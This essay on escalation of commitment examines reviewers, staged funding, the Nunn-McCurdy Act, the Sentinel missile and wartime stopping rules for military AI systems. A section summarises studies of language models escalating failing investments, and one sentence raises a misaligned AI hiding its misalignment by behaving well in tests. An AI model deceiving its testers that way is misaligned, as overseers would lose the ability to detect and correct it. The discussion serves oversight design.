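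Suppose a bank grades borrowers from 1 (safe) to 10 (failing) and sends every borrower graded 7 or worse to a special team. A loan officer who wants to keep an account has a reason to grade it 6. The special team then never sees the case, so its independence doesn't help. The bank is also worse informed than if it had no special team, because some of its 6s are really 7s. Any review that begins only when the people under review report trouble has this weakness, however good the reviewer's judgment is.

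### Outside consultants

A large project can far exceed its budget before anyone intervenes. In 1992, California's Department of Social Services began work on a statewide child-support system under a three-year, $75.5 million contract. By 1995, according to MIT Sloan Management Review's *Cutting Your Losses*, the system was still unfinished and its estimated cost had reached $260 million.

Denver's airport is a better-known case in which outsiders helped to change a project's course. It was due to open in October 1993 with an automated system carrying bags across the whole site. The system did not work, and the city postponed the opening several times. In 1994 the mayor, Wellington Webb, brought in Logplan, a German consulting firm that had played no part in the design. In August, after Logplan's assessment, he ordered a conventional back-up system, and the airport opened in February 1995.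 The city kept part of the automated system, so this was de-escalation by changing the project rather than abandoning it.

Webb was not new to the project, because the city had signed the baggage contract during his term. The consultants gave him an assessment from people with no design to defend, and he had the authority to act on it. It's hard to say how much they mattered. By 1994 the failure was public and every month of delay was expensive, so Webb might have ordered the back-up without them.

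Kathryn Kadous and Lisa Sedor (2004) found that third-party consultation prevents escalation only under narrow conditions, which depend on how the consultant mentally organises the information about a project. People organise information around their task, so a consultant hired to give general advice may miss facts against the project that a consultant who has to recommend stopping or continuing would notice in the same file.

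Concern for reputation can also discourage people from recommending that a project stop. In the trust experiments described earlier, observers had some reason to favour people who had escalated, because those people later returned 15% more of the money. If persistence is a sign of a reliable partner, a leader who quits on a reviewer's advice may lose trust even when the advice is right. A consultant who hopes for more work from the same client might then prefer to recommend continuing for another six months. The point about consultants is a guess, since the experiments concerned decision-makers and not their advisers.

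### Language models as reviewers

An AI system has no career to protect and usually no part in the original decision, so it might seem an ideal reviewer. Barkett, Long and Kröger (2025), in *Getting out of the Big-Muddy*, looked for escalation in o4-mini, an OpenAI model from April 2025, over 6,500 trials. In 2,000 of them the model played the financial officer in Staw's case. Its average allocations to the earlier choice, out of $20 million, are set beside those of the people in the 2025 replication:

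| | Failing, chose it | Failing, inherited it | Succeeding, chose it | Succeeding, inherited it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| o4-mini | $4.65 million | $5.18 million | $14.41 million | $14.19 million |
| People | $8.41 million | $6.99 million | $11.49 million | $9.02 million |

The model's allocations differed by $9 million to $10 million between success and failure, while people's differed by $2 million to $3 million. The model also allocated slightly less to its own failures than to inherited ones, the opposite of Staw's result. If following the results is the right policy in this task, the model allocated the money better than people did.

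One reason for doubt is that Staw's experiment was probably in a language model's training data. Bose (2026), in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, tried to control for this by testing gpt-oss-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model, on both textbook versions of psychology experiments and versions with invented content. The model showed no sunk-cost effect in any condition, whereas in people earlier spending raises the rate of continuing by about 35 percentage points. Memorization of the famous cases is therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation.

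The other trials by Barkett and colleagues are less reassuring. When o4-mini advised a vice-president who wanted to put more money into a failing division, it agreed in none of 500 trials. It supported only 12.6% of proposals to move money out of a failing division, but 85.8% of proposals to move money out of a recovering one. These figures need caution because Barkett and colleagues say in one place that they counted support for the vice-president's plan and in another that they counted support for escalation, which are incompatible. If they counted support for the plan, an adviser like this would cause many false stops.

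In another 500 trials, two copies of the model discussed a failing investment over three rounds of messages. They escalated in 46.2% of trials when one copy decided and the other advised, and in 99.2% when the two were equals. If this result holds, it is a serious problem for anyone hoping that a panel of AI reviewers would correct one another's mistakes. However, the published figures are inconsistent. The average share of funds across all the trials is reported as 48.7%, although the two groups average 46.2% and 99.2%. The result needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

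Barkett and colleagues told the model that it was a vice-president who had championed a declining division for more than twenty years. The vice-president had stock options that depended on the division, an insecure job, and a divorce and a child's university fees to pay for. Across 2,000 trials, the model gave the division an average of 69% of a $50 million budget. The study had no comparison group without this story. Someone with those stock options might also have sound personal reasons to favour the division, so the model may simply have played the role well. A developer could unintentionally give a reviewing model a sponsor's outlook, for example by introducing it as a loyal member of the project team.

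A more realistic danger is the record of past work that an AI agent reads before it starts. Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, had models answer questions by searching small collections of fictional documents. Each model started with a history of ten fruitless search steps or, for comparison, a neutral history of the same shape and length. Seven of the nine models tested this way were 4 to 17 percentage points less likely to switch to a productive line of search after the fruitless history, including Claude Opus 5 at 15 points. Qwen3-Next was 64 points less likely to switch, and MiniMax M2.5 was unaffected.

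Xiao and Yu also varied whether the history described the fruitless work as the model's own or as somebody else's, and detected no difference. Telling an AI reviewer that another team did the work, the simplest way to make it independent, may therefore not be enough. Ownership did matter in a different kind of test, reported in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind in Large Language Models* (2025). A model tended to stick to an earlier answer if it could see that the answer was its own. When it believed that the answer came from another model, it changed its mind about equally often whether the answer was visible (33.2%) or hidden (31.3%). Ownership may matter for a stated conclusion but not for a history of work that leads the reader to continue it. Withholding the history from the reviewer, including any earlier conclusions, addresses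 both problems.

Models also differ from one another. In *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026), GPT-5 persisted with its chosen goals more than people did and completed fewer goals as a result, while Gemini 2.5 Pro behaved much like people. An organisation that wants an AI reviewer would have to test the particular model, with the instructions and documents it will receive, on both past projects that deserved to continue and ones that deserved to end.

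### What makes a reviewer independent?

A sponsor who chooses the reviewer will tend to choose someone who likes the project, and that person will probably persist about as long as the sponsor would. Whoever bears the loss if the project fails should therefore appoint the reviewer, which in the customs example might be the finance ministry. The same body should control the reviewer's fee and chances of future work. It can check what candidates said about the project at its launch, but choosing only known opponents would lead to good projects being stopped instead of bad ones being continued. A reviewer who recommends continuing then has that choice to defend, so a long project needs a new reviewer from time to time, even though each one has to learn the subject again. For the same reason that sponsors shouldn't appoint human reviewers, they shouldn't choose an AI reviewer's model or write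 its instructions.

Biyalogorsky and colleagues recommend giving the decision to someone with no prior beliefs about the project, but a person who knows nothing about a customs system cannot estimate its chance of working. The reviewer needs the test results, the engineering record, the cost of finishing and the state of the fallback, and should get them directly from the people who produced them. The $80 million already spent can be left out because it cancels out of the forward-looking test. The sponsor's case for the project can come last, after the reviewer has written down a first estimate of the chance of success. The agency can then see how far the sponsor's arguments moved that estimate and check whether they contained any new facts. Kadous and Sedor's work suggests also telling the reviewer at the outset that the question is whether to stop.

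A reviewer may only give advice or may have the power to end the project's funding. Managers can easily ignore advice, but a reviewer who can stop the project gives them more reason to hide bad news, as the lenders did. It helps to hold reviews on fixed dates, whether or not anybody has reported trouble, and to let the reviewer inspect the data and talk to engineers without asking the sponsor. With those arrangements in place, a reasonable compromise is for funding to lapse unless the reviewer supports continuing or a named official overrides the reviewer and gives written reasons. This rule will stop some good projects, because a cautious reviewer can end one by doing nothing. Where the old system no longer works and a stop would close the ports, the agency might prefer that funding continue unless the reviewer objects.

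The findings should reach someone who can act on them and did not sponsor the project. If they go only to the sponsor, the sponsor can delay them, summarise them favourably or commission a second opinion. Sending the full report to the sponsor and the funder on the same day is an easy way to prevent this. Publishing the findings puts more pressure on the funder. It may also protect a leader who wants to stop the project, because following a published outside finding looks less like weakness than a private change of mind. But engineers may speak less freely to a reviewer who will publish what they say. One compromise is to publish the recommendation and the main figures while keeping the interviews confidential.

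## Does paying in stages make it easier to stop?

A stopping rule or a critical review has to interrupt a project that is already funded, whereas a project funded in stages ends unless the funder agrees to pay again. Economists describe the first instalment as the price of a real option, the right but not the obligation to invest more later. The term comes from financial options, which let their holder buy or sell an asset at a fixed price until a set date.

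### The option to abandon

Suppose the customs agency is also considering a network of automatic cargo scanners. A working network would be worth $100 million, and the engineers put the chance of getting one at 50%. A pilot at one port would cost $10 million, and the rest of the network another $50 million. Paying for everything at once has an expected value of 0.5 × $100 million − $60 million = −$10 million, so the agency should refuse.

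It could pay for the pilot alone. Suppose the pilot succeeds 80% of the time if the full network is going to work, and 20% of the time if it is not. The pilot is then equally likely to succeed or fail. The chance that the network will work rises to 80% after a success and drops to 20% after a failure. In millions of dollars, and counting the cost of the pilot, the agency can expect:

| | Pilot succeeds | Pilot fails | Average |
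| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Build the network either way | 80 − 50 − 10 = 20 | 20 − 50 − 10 = −40 | −10 |
| Build it only after a success | 20 | −10 | 5 |

So the pilot is worth paying for, although the project as a whole is not. The entire gain of $15 million comes from the cases in which the agency stops. If it builds the network even after a failed pilot, it averages −$10 million, the same as without stages. If it stops after only a share q of failures, the average in millions of dollars is −10 + 15q, so it has to stop after at least two-thirds of failures to break even. If it always stops after a failure but spends another $10 million first, it averages zero.

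Staged funding can therefore do harm. An agency that had to decide on the whole network at once would have turned it down and lost nothing. With staged funding, the agency approves the network because it expects to stop after a bad result. If it wouldn't actually stop, the project costs it $10 million on average.

### Can anyone show that a project has failed?

Adner and Levinthal (2004), in *What Is Not a Real Option*, argue that many companies make this mistake. Unlike the holder of a financial option, a project manager has no market price to consult, can always try to improve the project, and often faces no fixed expiry date. A failed test shows only that the team missed the target with that much time and money. Another year, a different design or a different group of customers might still bring success. Adner and Levinthal call this the "impossibility of proving failure". In the scanner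 example, a sponsor whose pilot misses too much contraband could propose using the scanners to count pallets instead.

People at different levels also see the same project differently. An executive with twenty projects can tolerate losing one, but the loss may end the career of the manager who runs it. Adner and Levinthal describe this as the difference between holding the option and being the option. One technology firm told them about its "death row" of projects, which it had formally recognised as needing to end but which kept being allowed to continue.

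Their remedy is to fix the acceptable uses, technical approaches and deadlines at the start. They accept that a firm that enforces such limits will throw away some useful discoveries, so they think options reasoning suits a foreign factory or a technology licence better than open-ended research.

McGrath, Ferrier and Mendelow, in *Real Options as Engines of Choice and Heterogeneity*, reply that abandonment is only one kind of flexibility. A firm can also wait, change the scale of a project or redirect it. Criteria written at the start reflect only what the firm knew then, and much of the point of an early investment is to learn more. They imagine an expedition sailing up an unmapped river in search of gold. It finds the gold nearer the coast than expected, and its backers build a railway instead of relying on boats. A rule tied to the original route might have ended the search too early.

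McGrath and colleagues also describe a case from 2001, in which McGrath advised a company team working on Bluetooth, then a new wireless technology. The team had planned heavy, irreversible spending on services in public places because it assumed that millions of devices would be in use within three years. It switched to small markets where customers would pay for what the technology could already do. The company later closed the separate venture and moved the work into an existing business. They say the project was easier to redirect because less money had been spent. This is one case, reported by the adviser, and it ended in roughly the kind of abandonment that Adner and Levinthal think essential.

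McGrath and colleagues blame famous failures, such as the Iridium satellite-phone project, largely on firms that did not apply options reasoning with discipline. This defence of options reasoning is hard to test, since any project that escalates can count as undisciplined. Adner and Levinthal object in *Real options and real tradeoffs* (2004) that such replies treat a trade-off as a simple problem of implementation, when a firm that stops reliably has to give up some of what it discovers on the way.

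Two other replies are more optimistic about organisations. Zardkoohi, in *Do Real Options Lead to Escalation of Commitment?* (2004), argues that escalation is likely mainly outside unregulated, profit-seeking firms, and that the best time to act on an option is hard to set in advance when returns are volatile. Kogut and Kulatilaka, in *Real options pricing and organizations* (2004), expect organisations to invent rules of thumb to counter their own biases, because those that ignore such investments do badly. Neither argument is very reassuring for governments, since a defence ministry is regulated, doesn't seek profit, and is rarely shut down for failing to stop a project.

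Much of the dispute is about which error is worse. Adner and Levinthal worry more about false continuations, and McGrath and colleagues about false stops. Where a false continuation would be much worse, a funder should prefer rigid limits and accept the lost discoveries. It can recover some of them by letting the sponsor reapply with the new goal, as a new project that competes with others for money. The contraband-scanning project would then still have ended, and using the scanners to count pallets would need its own business case.

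### Stage gates at Sony Ericsson

Many companies develop products through a stage-gate process. They divide the work into stages, and at each gate managers review the business case before releasing more money. Klingebiel and Esser (2020), in *Stage-Gate Escalation*, studied this process at Sony Ericsson, a former mobile phone maker, and found that commitment to projects could escalate despite the gates.

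Early on, uncertainty made a business case hard to disprove. Information that could disprove it became easier to get later, but by then people were increasingly concerned with completing the project, which discouraged them from updating the case. When somebody did revise a case downwards, the project received more attention from the organisation, which seems to have made it less likely to end. Klingebiel and Esser found the same three patterns in data from a second company.

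The early pattern is like a pilot that cannot fail. If the scanner pilot succeeded 80% of the time whether or not the network would work, the agency would learn nothing from a success, and its $10 million would buy no option. The later pattern is easier to correct, for instance by having someone outside the team update the business case before each payment.

The strangest of these findings is that bad news protected projects from cancellation. Senior managers may respond to bad news with extra staff and a rescue plan, and people who have just worked on a rescue have a new reason to want it to succeed. Some of the rescued projects may also have deserved to continue, so the lower rate of cancellation does not by itself show bad judgement. Still, both organisations were companies, which counts against the idea that escalation mostly affects other kinds of organisation.

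Gates can also cause the opposite error. *Get fat fast* examines whether they lead companies to discard projects that would have succeeded, and considers work whose size people usually underestimate at the start. Such a project is likely to look worse at its first gate than it did in the original plan, even if it is still worth finishing.

### Telling people that they are buying an option

How a funder describes a project at the start may change how people react to later news. *Do We Really Need to Change the Decision Maker?* (Boulding, Guha and Staelin, 2017) reports several studies in which participants received the initial information about a project in the format of a real option. Those who had been involved in the first decision then saw later news about a key event as more negative and more important, and they escalated less, which reverses the usual finding. Boulding and colleagues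 conclude that, in such settings, an organisation does better to keep the original decision-maker than to bring in a new one.

The advice is striking because two of the three researchers, Boulding and Staelin, had found in 1997 that a new decision-maker was the most effective of their five aids. Both results can hold if the format changes what people commit to in their first decision. Someone who approves a product launch has backed the product, while someone who buys an option has backed a plan to look at a particular event and then decide, so stopping after bad news is consistent with the original choice. A newcomer has made no such plan and may not realise how much the event matters.

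This only works if there is an event to look for. Sony Ericsson's managers had gates, but early on they had no result that could disprove the business case. Describing the project as an option would not have given them one. Dropping independent review because of these studies also seems unwise, since the original decision-maker in a real organisation has a reputation and a career at stake. A funder can have the sponsor write down the decisive event at the start and still have someone else judge whether it has happened.

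### When paying again is the right decision

In the cases so far, the funder who pays the second instalment of a failing project has been making a mistake. The economists Mathias Dewatripont and Eric Maskin showed in *Credit and Efficiency in Centralized and Decentralized Economies* (1995) that staged funding can also break down when everyone calculates correctly. They wanted to explain what the Hungarian economist János Kornai called the soft budget constraint. State-owned firms under socialism expected the government to cover their losses, so they took little notice of profit.

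In their model, a bank lends to entrepreneurs without knowing whose projects are good. A good project pays off after one instalment. A poor one needs two. Suppose each instalment is $10 million, and a poor project returns $15 million once it is complete but nothing if the bank stops halfway. The bank would never knowingly spend $20 million to get $15 million. But once it has paid the first instalment, it faces a different choice:

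- If it stops, it loses the $10 million already spent.
- If it pays again, it spends another $10 million, receives $15 million and loses only $5 million overall.

The bank should pay again under the forward-looking test. The entrepreneur benefits from a completed project, perhaps through her reputation or salary, and would be worse off if the bank stopped it. She applies for the loan because she can predict that the bank will pay again. If the bank could commit to stopping, she wouldn't apply and the bank would lose nothing. But its threat to stop isn't credible, because carrying it out would cost the bank $5 million. Dewatripont and Maskin add that threatening her with legal penalties may not help either if the project can't be finished without her.

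Splitting the loan between two banks can make the threat to stop funding credible. The first bank has only $10 million, so the second instalment has to come from another bank, which cannot see how carefully the first has monitored the project. The second bank wants a share of the proceeds, so the first has less reason to monitor, and the project becomes less valuable. If a completed project now returns only $9 million after monitoring costs, no bank will lend another $10 million to finish it. Entrepreneurs with poor projects foresee this and do not apply.

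A funder that makes itself unable to pay twice avoids continuing some projects it should stop, but it also loses some good projects that take a long time to pay off. In a fuller version of the model, an economy can settle into either small banks with short projects or large banks with long ones. Everyone is better off with the large banks, even though they also finance some poor projects.

The scanner agency can fall into the same trap by spending most of its money before the pilot result arrives. Suppose the total cost is still $60 million and the pilot is just as informative, but the sponsor arranges to buy most of the equipment first. The agency has then spent $45 million before it sees the result, and finishing costs only $15 million more. After a failed pilot, the expected benefit of finishing is still $20 million, so finishing is worth $5 million more than stopping. The agency is therefore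 right to build the network whatever the pilot shows, and the project as a whole is back to an expected loss of $10 million. In this example, the option to stop has value only if at least $20 million remains unspent when the result arrives.

A sponsor who understands this will want to buy equipment early and test late, but a funder should want cheap, informative tests before the large contracts. Independent reviewers cannot fix a badly timed instalment, because an honest reviewer would also recommend finishing. A state cannot easily copy the two banks either. It can require a different ministry or a legislative vote for the second payment, as some legislatures do with war funding, but the second funder draws on the same treasury and may want the finished system just as much.

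### A law that presumes termination

The United States has tried to build a presumption of stopping into its weapons spending. Congress passed the Nunn-McCurdy Act in 1982 to restrain the growing cost of the Pentagon's largest programmes. The law compares the cost per unit, for example per missile, with the programme's current baseline estimate and with its original one. The Congressional Research Service's *DOD Cost Overruns and The Nunn-McCurdy Act* (2025) gives these thresholds:

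| | Growth over current baseline | Growth over original baseline |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Significant breach | 15% | 30% |
| Critical breach | 25% | 50% |

A significant breach leads to a report to Congress. After a critical breach, the defence secretary has to find the cause and estimate the cost of finishing the programme as planned, of finishing a reduced version and of using an alternative. Under the U.S. Code, the secretary must then terminate the programme unless, within 60 days of the due date for a cost report, he or she certifies in writing to Congress that:

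- the programme is essential to national security;
- no alternative would provide acceptable capability at lower cost;
- the Pentagon's director of cost assessment has found the new estimates reasonable;
- the programme has a higher priority than those that will lose money to pay for it;
- its managers are able to control its costs.

If the secretary does nothing, new funding for the programme's major contracts stops. According to PolicyRisk's *Breach of Significant Cost Growth Threshold or Critical Cost Growth Threshold*, which reproduces the law, the Pentagon may not commit funds to those contracts until Congress has received the report and the certification and has then been in session for 30 days. A programme that continues also loses its most recent development approval and must restructure and earn a new one before signing further contracts, with limited exceptions.

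On paper, this is a stronger stopping rule than any in the experiments. It has a measurable indicator, a threshold and a deadline, and the programme ends by default unless an official overrides the rule with written reasons. The tests for certification also come fairly close to the forward-looking test, since they cover alternatives and other uses of the money. But the official who can override the rule runs the department that sponsors the programme, and the director of cost assessment works for the same official.

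The override has become routine. In *The Nunn-McCurdy Act*, the Congressional Research Service counted 37 breaches from 2007 to 2015, 24 of them critical. The Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, writes in *Amend the Nunn-McCurdy Act to Improve Congressional Oversight* that a breach "rarely leads to cancellation". The exceptions include the Army's Armed Reconnaissance Helicopter in 2008 and its Ground Mobile Radio in 2011. Congress added the presumption of termination in 2009 partly because it worried that the Pentagon was not ending programmes with chronic cost growth.

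The soft budget constraint explains some of this. GAO's *Trends in Nunn-McCurdy Cost Breaches for Major Defense Acquisition Programs*, a 2011 study by Congress's audit office, found that nearly 40% of breaches came after the decision to start production, when a programme has fewer options for restructuring. The Congressional Research Service reports that more than half of the breaches from 2012 to 2021 came in the production phase. By that point the Pentagon has paid for most of the development, so finishing can be the better choice even if it should never have started the programme.

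A programme can breach the limit because the Pentagon buys fewer units, not because the programme is failing. If development costs $10 billion and each aircraft another $100 million, 100 aircraft cost $200 million each. If the Pentagon buys only 50, they cost $300 million each, a 50% rise that counts as a critical breach even without any overrun. The rarity of cancellation therefore does not show how often the override protected a programme that should have ended.

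The law may also deter breaches. The Congressional Research Service reports an average of 2.4 breaches a year in the decade from 2012, compared with about 5.7 a year in the 13 years from 1997. Sponsors may be making more honest estimates, or they may be padding the baseline to make growth harder to detect. They have looked for ways round the rule before. The Pentagon could once avoid a breach by giving a programme a new baseline, much as loan officers avoided grading a borrower badly, until Congress also required a comparison with the original estimate.

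### The Sentinel missile

Sentinel is the planned replacement for the Minuteman III, the land-based nuclear missile that the United States has kept in service for about 50 years. The programme involves replacing more than 600 facilities across five states. It had a critical breach in January 2024, and in July the Pentagon certified that it should continue.

Certification still brought changes to the programme. Scanlon (2026) reports in *Sentinel ICBM program hit by software delays, Minuteman extension risks* that the under secretary responsible for acquisition withdrew approval for full development and ordered a restructuring. Officials are considering redesigning parts of the system and changing its requirements. GAO regards the breach as an opportunity to correct long-standing problems, including the design of the launch facilities. In practice, then, the law led to a review, although it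 is written as a rule for ending programmes.

By February 2026 Sentinel's estimated cost was at least $141 billion, and its first flight had slipped by about four years, to March 2028. The Air Force and the main contractor, Northrop Grumman, had still not settled the software design or a delivery schedule. Whether continuing is a mistake depends heavily on whether the Air Force can keep the old missile, Minuteman III, working safely for decades. If it can, it has the option of cancelling Sentinel and starting again. If it can't, and the government is determined to have land-based missiles, Sentinel will pass the test that no cheaper alternative exists almost however much its cost rises. Each year of delay also makes Minuteman III a weaker fallback, so a programme can become harder to cancel by running late. To keep the threat of cancellation credible, a government has to keep funding the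 old system.

### Changes since December 2025

Congress amended the law in the defence act of December 2025. The text in PolicyRisk's *Breach of Critical Cost Growth Threshold* no longer requires the secretary to consult the Joint Requirements Oversight Council, a panel of senior officers, when reassessing a programme. An alternative now counts against certification if it provides acceptable capability at lower cost, even if it doesn't meet a formal joint military requirement. This could make cancellation easier, because a cheaper and less ambitious system may now qualify. It also gives the secretary more freedom to decide what is acceptable.

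The act's main purpose was speed. The House Armed Services Committee's *Reforming Acquisition to Deliver for Our Warfighters* says the act exempts smaller programmes from regulatory burdens and puts a single portfolio executive in charge of managing programmes. Adner and Levinthal's distinction suggests such an executive might find it easier to end one programme among many, provided he or she did not champion it.

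Fewer programmes now fall under the presumption of termination. The threshold for research spending used to be $300 million in 1990 dollars, or about $525 million in 2020 dollars. PolicyRisk's *Major Defense Acquisition Programs* gives the present figure as $1 billion in 2024 dollars. The definition also excludes highly sensitive classified programmes and, in the text that CustomsMobile reproduces, programmes for software and associated hardware that follow a separate purchasing procedure. An AI system bought under that procedure could exceed its budget many times over without triggering the presumption. The presumption also depends only on cost, so it would not apply to a system that stayed within budget but turned out to be unsafe.

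## Why might these mechanisms fail in wartime?

In war, an enemy may gain a great deal by interfering with stopping rules, because a rule can determine whether its opponent stays in a province or keeps using a weapon. A company's rivals seldom gain much this way. Secrecy, haste and emergency powers also make it easier for leaders to avoid stopping. The hardest objection to answer is that war can make it right to continue.

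### An enemy who knows the rule

An enemy can wait for a known decision date or try to push a known indicator across its threshold. In *Security Transitions*, Fetzer, Souza and colleagues (2021) found signs of this in Afghanistan, where NATO handed security to Afghan forces district by district from 2011. Insurgent violence fell after the handover, while foreign troops were still in the country to support the Afghans, and surged after the troops left. Military records and surveys of about 370,000 Afghans show the same pattern.

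One explanation is that the Taliban were lying low. Suppose NATO thinks there is a 40% chance that the insurgents are strong. Strong insurgents would do damage worth 100 after a withdrawal, weak ones would do none, and staying costs NATO 60. Leaving has an expected cost of only 40, so NATO leaves unless it learns that the insurgents are strong. If strong insurgents attack during the trial period, they reveal their strength and NATO stays. If they keep quiet, as weak ones would, NATO leaves and they can attack later, when it matters more to them. NATO therefore can't tell from a quiet trial period whether the insurgents are strong.

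Fetzer and colleagues looked for evidence that Afghan forces had simply fought better with NATO support, and found none. They could not rule out that the Taliban held back only to speed up NATO's departure, whatever NATO believed about the Taliban's strength. Either way, the low level of violence was a poor guide to what would follow.

A state can guard against manipulation by choosing an indicator that the enemy can't easily influence. For example, its own laboratory tests of an AI system are harder for an enemy to manipulate than the number of attacks in a district. It can also keep the exact threshold secret and deposit it with an outside body, though a secret threshold doesn't create the pressure to comply that a public one does. Neither measure protects the state completely. An enemy could stage failures so that the state abandons a good system, or find a flaw and wait to exploit it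 until the state depends on the system. A misaligned AI system might also hide its misalignment by behaving well in tests.

### Secrecy and haste

Independent reviewers need to see the evidence, but in wartime most people with security clearance work for the organisations running the war. Many of them will already believe in the system and may judge it no better than its sponsor would. Secrecy also makes it hard to check whether anyone followed the criteria set in advance. According to Fetzer and colleagues, a joint board was supposed to judge Afghan districts on four conditions, including security and the ability of local forces. But its assessments stayed secret, and the Afghan cabinet made the final choice, partly to balance ethnic groups.

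The best way to reconcile independent review with wartime secrecy is to give reviewers security clearances before a war starts. They need the technical evidence on the system and its fallback, but usually not the plans for upcoming offensives. A small permanent panel may grow close to the officers it reviews, so its members would need to change periodically.

Urgency favours those already in command, because they can act today and a reviewer may need weeks. The US Department of War (2026), the renamed Defense Department, issued an AI strategy on 9 January, seven weeks before the war with Iran began. In it the secretary, Pete Hegseth, calls for new AI models to reach the armed forces within 30 days of public release and lists testing, evaluation and certification among the areas where officials must remove "blockers". In a speech reported in Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes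 Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, he called such barriers operational risks.

Slow testing can lead to deaths if soldiers go without a system that works. But the need for haste is also a reason to write rules in advance, since a commander can apply one in minutes. Haste is more of a threat to a rule that only triggers a review, as the small commuting experiment by Henderson and colleagues suggested.

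### Moving the goal and suspending the rule

Leaders who don't want to stop can change what counts as success. During the Afghan handover, NATO changed its standards for evaluating local forces and began assessing brigades instead of the smaller battalions. Fetzer and colleagues note that NATO lost track of how ready the forces in each area were as a result.

The Department of War intends to decide which AI capabilities to fund or retire mainly by how much people use them and how they affect missions. Inkstick's *The Pentagon's AI Surge Is a Reckless, Unviable Defense Strategy* objects that success is measured by the rate of adoption, not reliability or performance. That is slightly unfair, because mission impact is a kind of performance. Usage is still a bad indicator for a safety rule, since troops may use an unsafe system every day until it fails, or use it heavily only because they have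 nothing else.

Some changes of goal are sensible. A state can approve them as new projects and still preserve its abandonment rule, as long as it keeps reporting the old indicator alongside the new one.

Leaders can use emergency powers to set a stopping rule aside openly. Hegseth's strategy creates a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" that can waive any requirement not set by statute. Such a board could suspend a stopping rule that was only department policy, but not one that Congress had enacted. A legislature can also shield a law from emergency powers, as Israel did with most of its basic laws. This protects the rule from the executive, but the legislature could still change its mind.

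Reviewers and engineers may also keep quiet for fear of being called disloyal. Hegseth promised "a wartime approach to people and policies that block this progress", and an engineer who finds a fault could reasonably fear being counted among those people. Leaders often add that public doubt encourages the enemy or damages the country's reputation for resolve. Iyengar and Monten (2008), in *Is there an 'emboldenment' effect*, compared Iraqi areas with more and less access to American news. They found that insurgent attacks rose by 7–10% after a spike in statements critical of the war, but the effect disappeared within a month. Later research on the same war found no such rise, so the effect may not exist. Even if it does, it does not justify suppressing a confidential safety report, which the enemy never sees.

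### When war changes the right answer

So far the replies have assumed that the stopping rule is correct and that leaders are trying to escape it. But a rule that is correct in peacetime can be wrong in war. Some notation:

- A is the AI system's advantage over its fallback.
- H is the harm if the system proves unsafe.
- q is the probability of that harm.

By keeping the system, the state gains A and loses qH on average. It should therefore keep the system only if A > qH, that is, if q < A/H. This is the same forward-looking test, with the value of the fallback already subtracted.

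Suppose H is 1,000. In peacetime the system mainly saves staff time, so A is 10 and the limit on q is 1%. In war the same system detects incoming missiles sooner than the fallback would, so A is 50 and the limit is 5%. If the estimate of q from tests is 3%, the expected harm is 30, so the state gains 20 by dropping the system in peacetime and 20 by keeping it in war. A state that applied its peacetime limit in war would make a false stop.

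War can also raise H and q. Commanders may connect the system to more weapons or use it in untested conditions. If H rises to 5,000, the wartime limit is 50/5,000, or 1% again, so being at war does not by itself justify a looser limit.

Hegseth's strategy includes the sentence "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". In this report's notation, he asserts that A exceeds qH for military AI in general. That may be true of many systems, but the strategy gives no value of q at which it would stop being true, so no test result could count against it. A strategy document can't include this calculation for every system, but somebody has to do it for each one that could cause great harm.

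### Justified changes and rationalisations

The limit A/H does not depend on q. A failed safety test raises q, but it doesn't make the system more useful or an accident less harmful, so it is never a reason to loosen the limit. If a minister raises the limit from 1% to 5% a week after tests put q at 3%, and nothing in the war has changed, the minister is probably rationalising.

A change to the limit is justified only if an event has altered A or H, such as the enemy deploying a missile that the fallback cannot detect. The change should be proportionate to the event, so raising the limit fivefold requires a system five times as valuable or an accident one-fifth as harmful. The minister should also be willing to lower the limit once the enemy has run out of those missiles. It would help if the people estimating A and H had not seen the latest safety results, because then they couldn't adjust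 their figures to produce the answer somebody wants.

Writing both thresholds in peacetime makes rationalising harder. Suppose the rule sets limits of 1% in peace and 5% in war. If tests put q at 7%, a minister can no longer argue that the war justifies more risk, because the 5% limit already allows for the war. At 7%, the expected harm is 70 and the advantage is 50, so the system should be abandoned.

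Someone still has to decide which threshold applies. Under Hegseth's strategy, officials are to weigh risks "as if we were at war", which would have brought the looser threshold into force before the war with Iran. The sponsor therefore shouldn't make that decision. A legislature's vote to authorise force is one possible trigger, though governments often fight without one. The peacetime estimate of A may also turn out badly wrong if nobody imagined the war that occurs, and having two thresholds cannot correct that error.

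A good fallback makes stopping easier because it lowers A, the AI system's wartime advantage over the fallback. If the state has kept crews trained on an improved version of the old system, A might be 20 instead of 50. The risk limit is then 2%, so a 3% risk is again a reason to stop. The state is also better off with the improved fallback. With the poor fallback, keeping the AI system was worth 20 more than dropping it. The improved fallback is worth 30 more than the poor one, so switching to it is worth 10 more than keeping the AI system.

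The Department of War's strategy could both strengthen and weaken fallbacks. It requires AI components that another supplier can replace without the main contractor's help, which would make it easier to remove an unsafe model, provided the replacement doesn't share the fault. But it also directs the forces to put aside "legacy approaches to combat", and exercises that make no meaningful use of AI may lose resources. Units that stop practising without AI become worse at fighting without it. That raises A, and therefore the risk a state should rationally accept, even though the AI system is no better.

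### Ulysses and his crew

Setting a wartime limit in peacetime is a form of self-binding, also called precommitment. The usual example is Ulysses, who has his crew tie him to the mast so that he can hear the Sirens without going to them. *The intimate contest for self-command* (1980), by the economist Thomas Schelling, opens with this story. His lecture *Ethics, Law, and Self-Command* describes the general case, in which a person knows he will later choose differently than he would now, and would settle the matter now if he could.

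The philosopher Jon Elster defines commitment more strictly. As Verbeek (2007) explains it, people commit themselves when they act now to reduce the options they will have later. By that standard, a stopping rule with an override commits nobody, because it can make continuing harder but not impossible.

Schelling (1984), in *Self-command in practice, in policy, and in a theory of rational choice*, advised people to use bright lines, allow no exceptions, and require notice before a relapse. The notice period suits governments well, since an override that takes effect after two weeks gives a minister time to withdraw it. A ban on exceptions suits them less well, because a government writing a rule in peacetime doesn't know what the next war will be like, whereas someone giving up cigarettes knows what the temptation will be.

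In *Ulysses Unbound*, the political scientist Krzysztof Pelc (2026) asks how the shipmates know which Ulysses to trust. The answer is easy with the Sirens, because the Ulysses who begs them to untie him is under a spell. A wartime leader who wants to break a peacetime rule may be trying to save face, or may have learned something that the people who wrote the rule could not have known.

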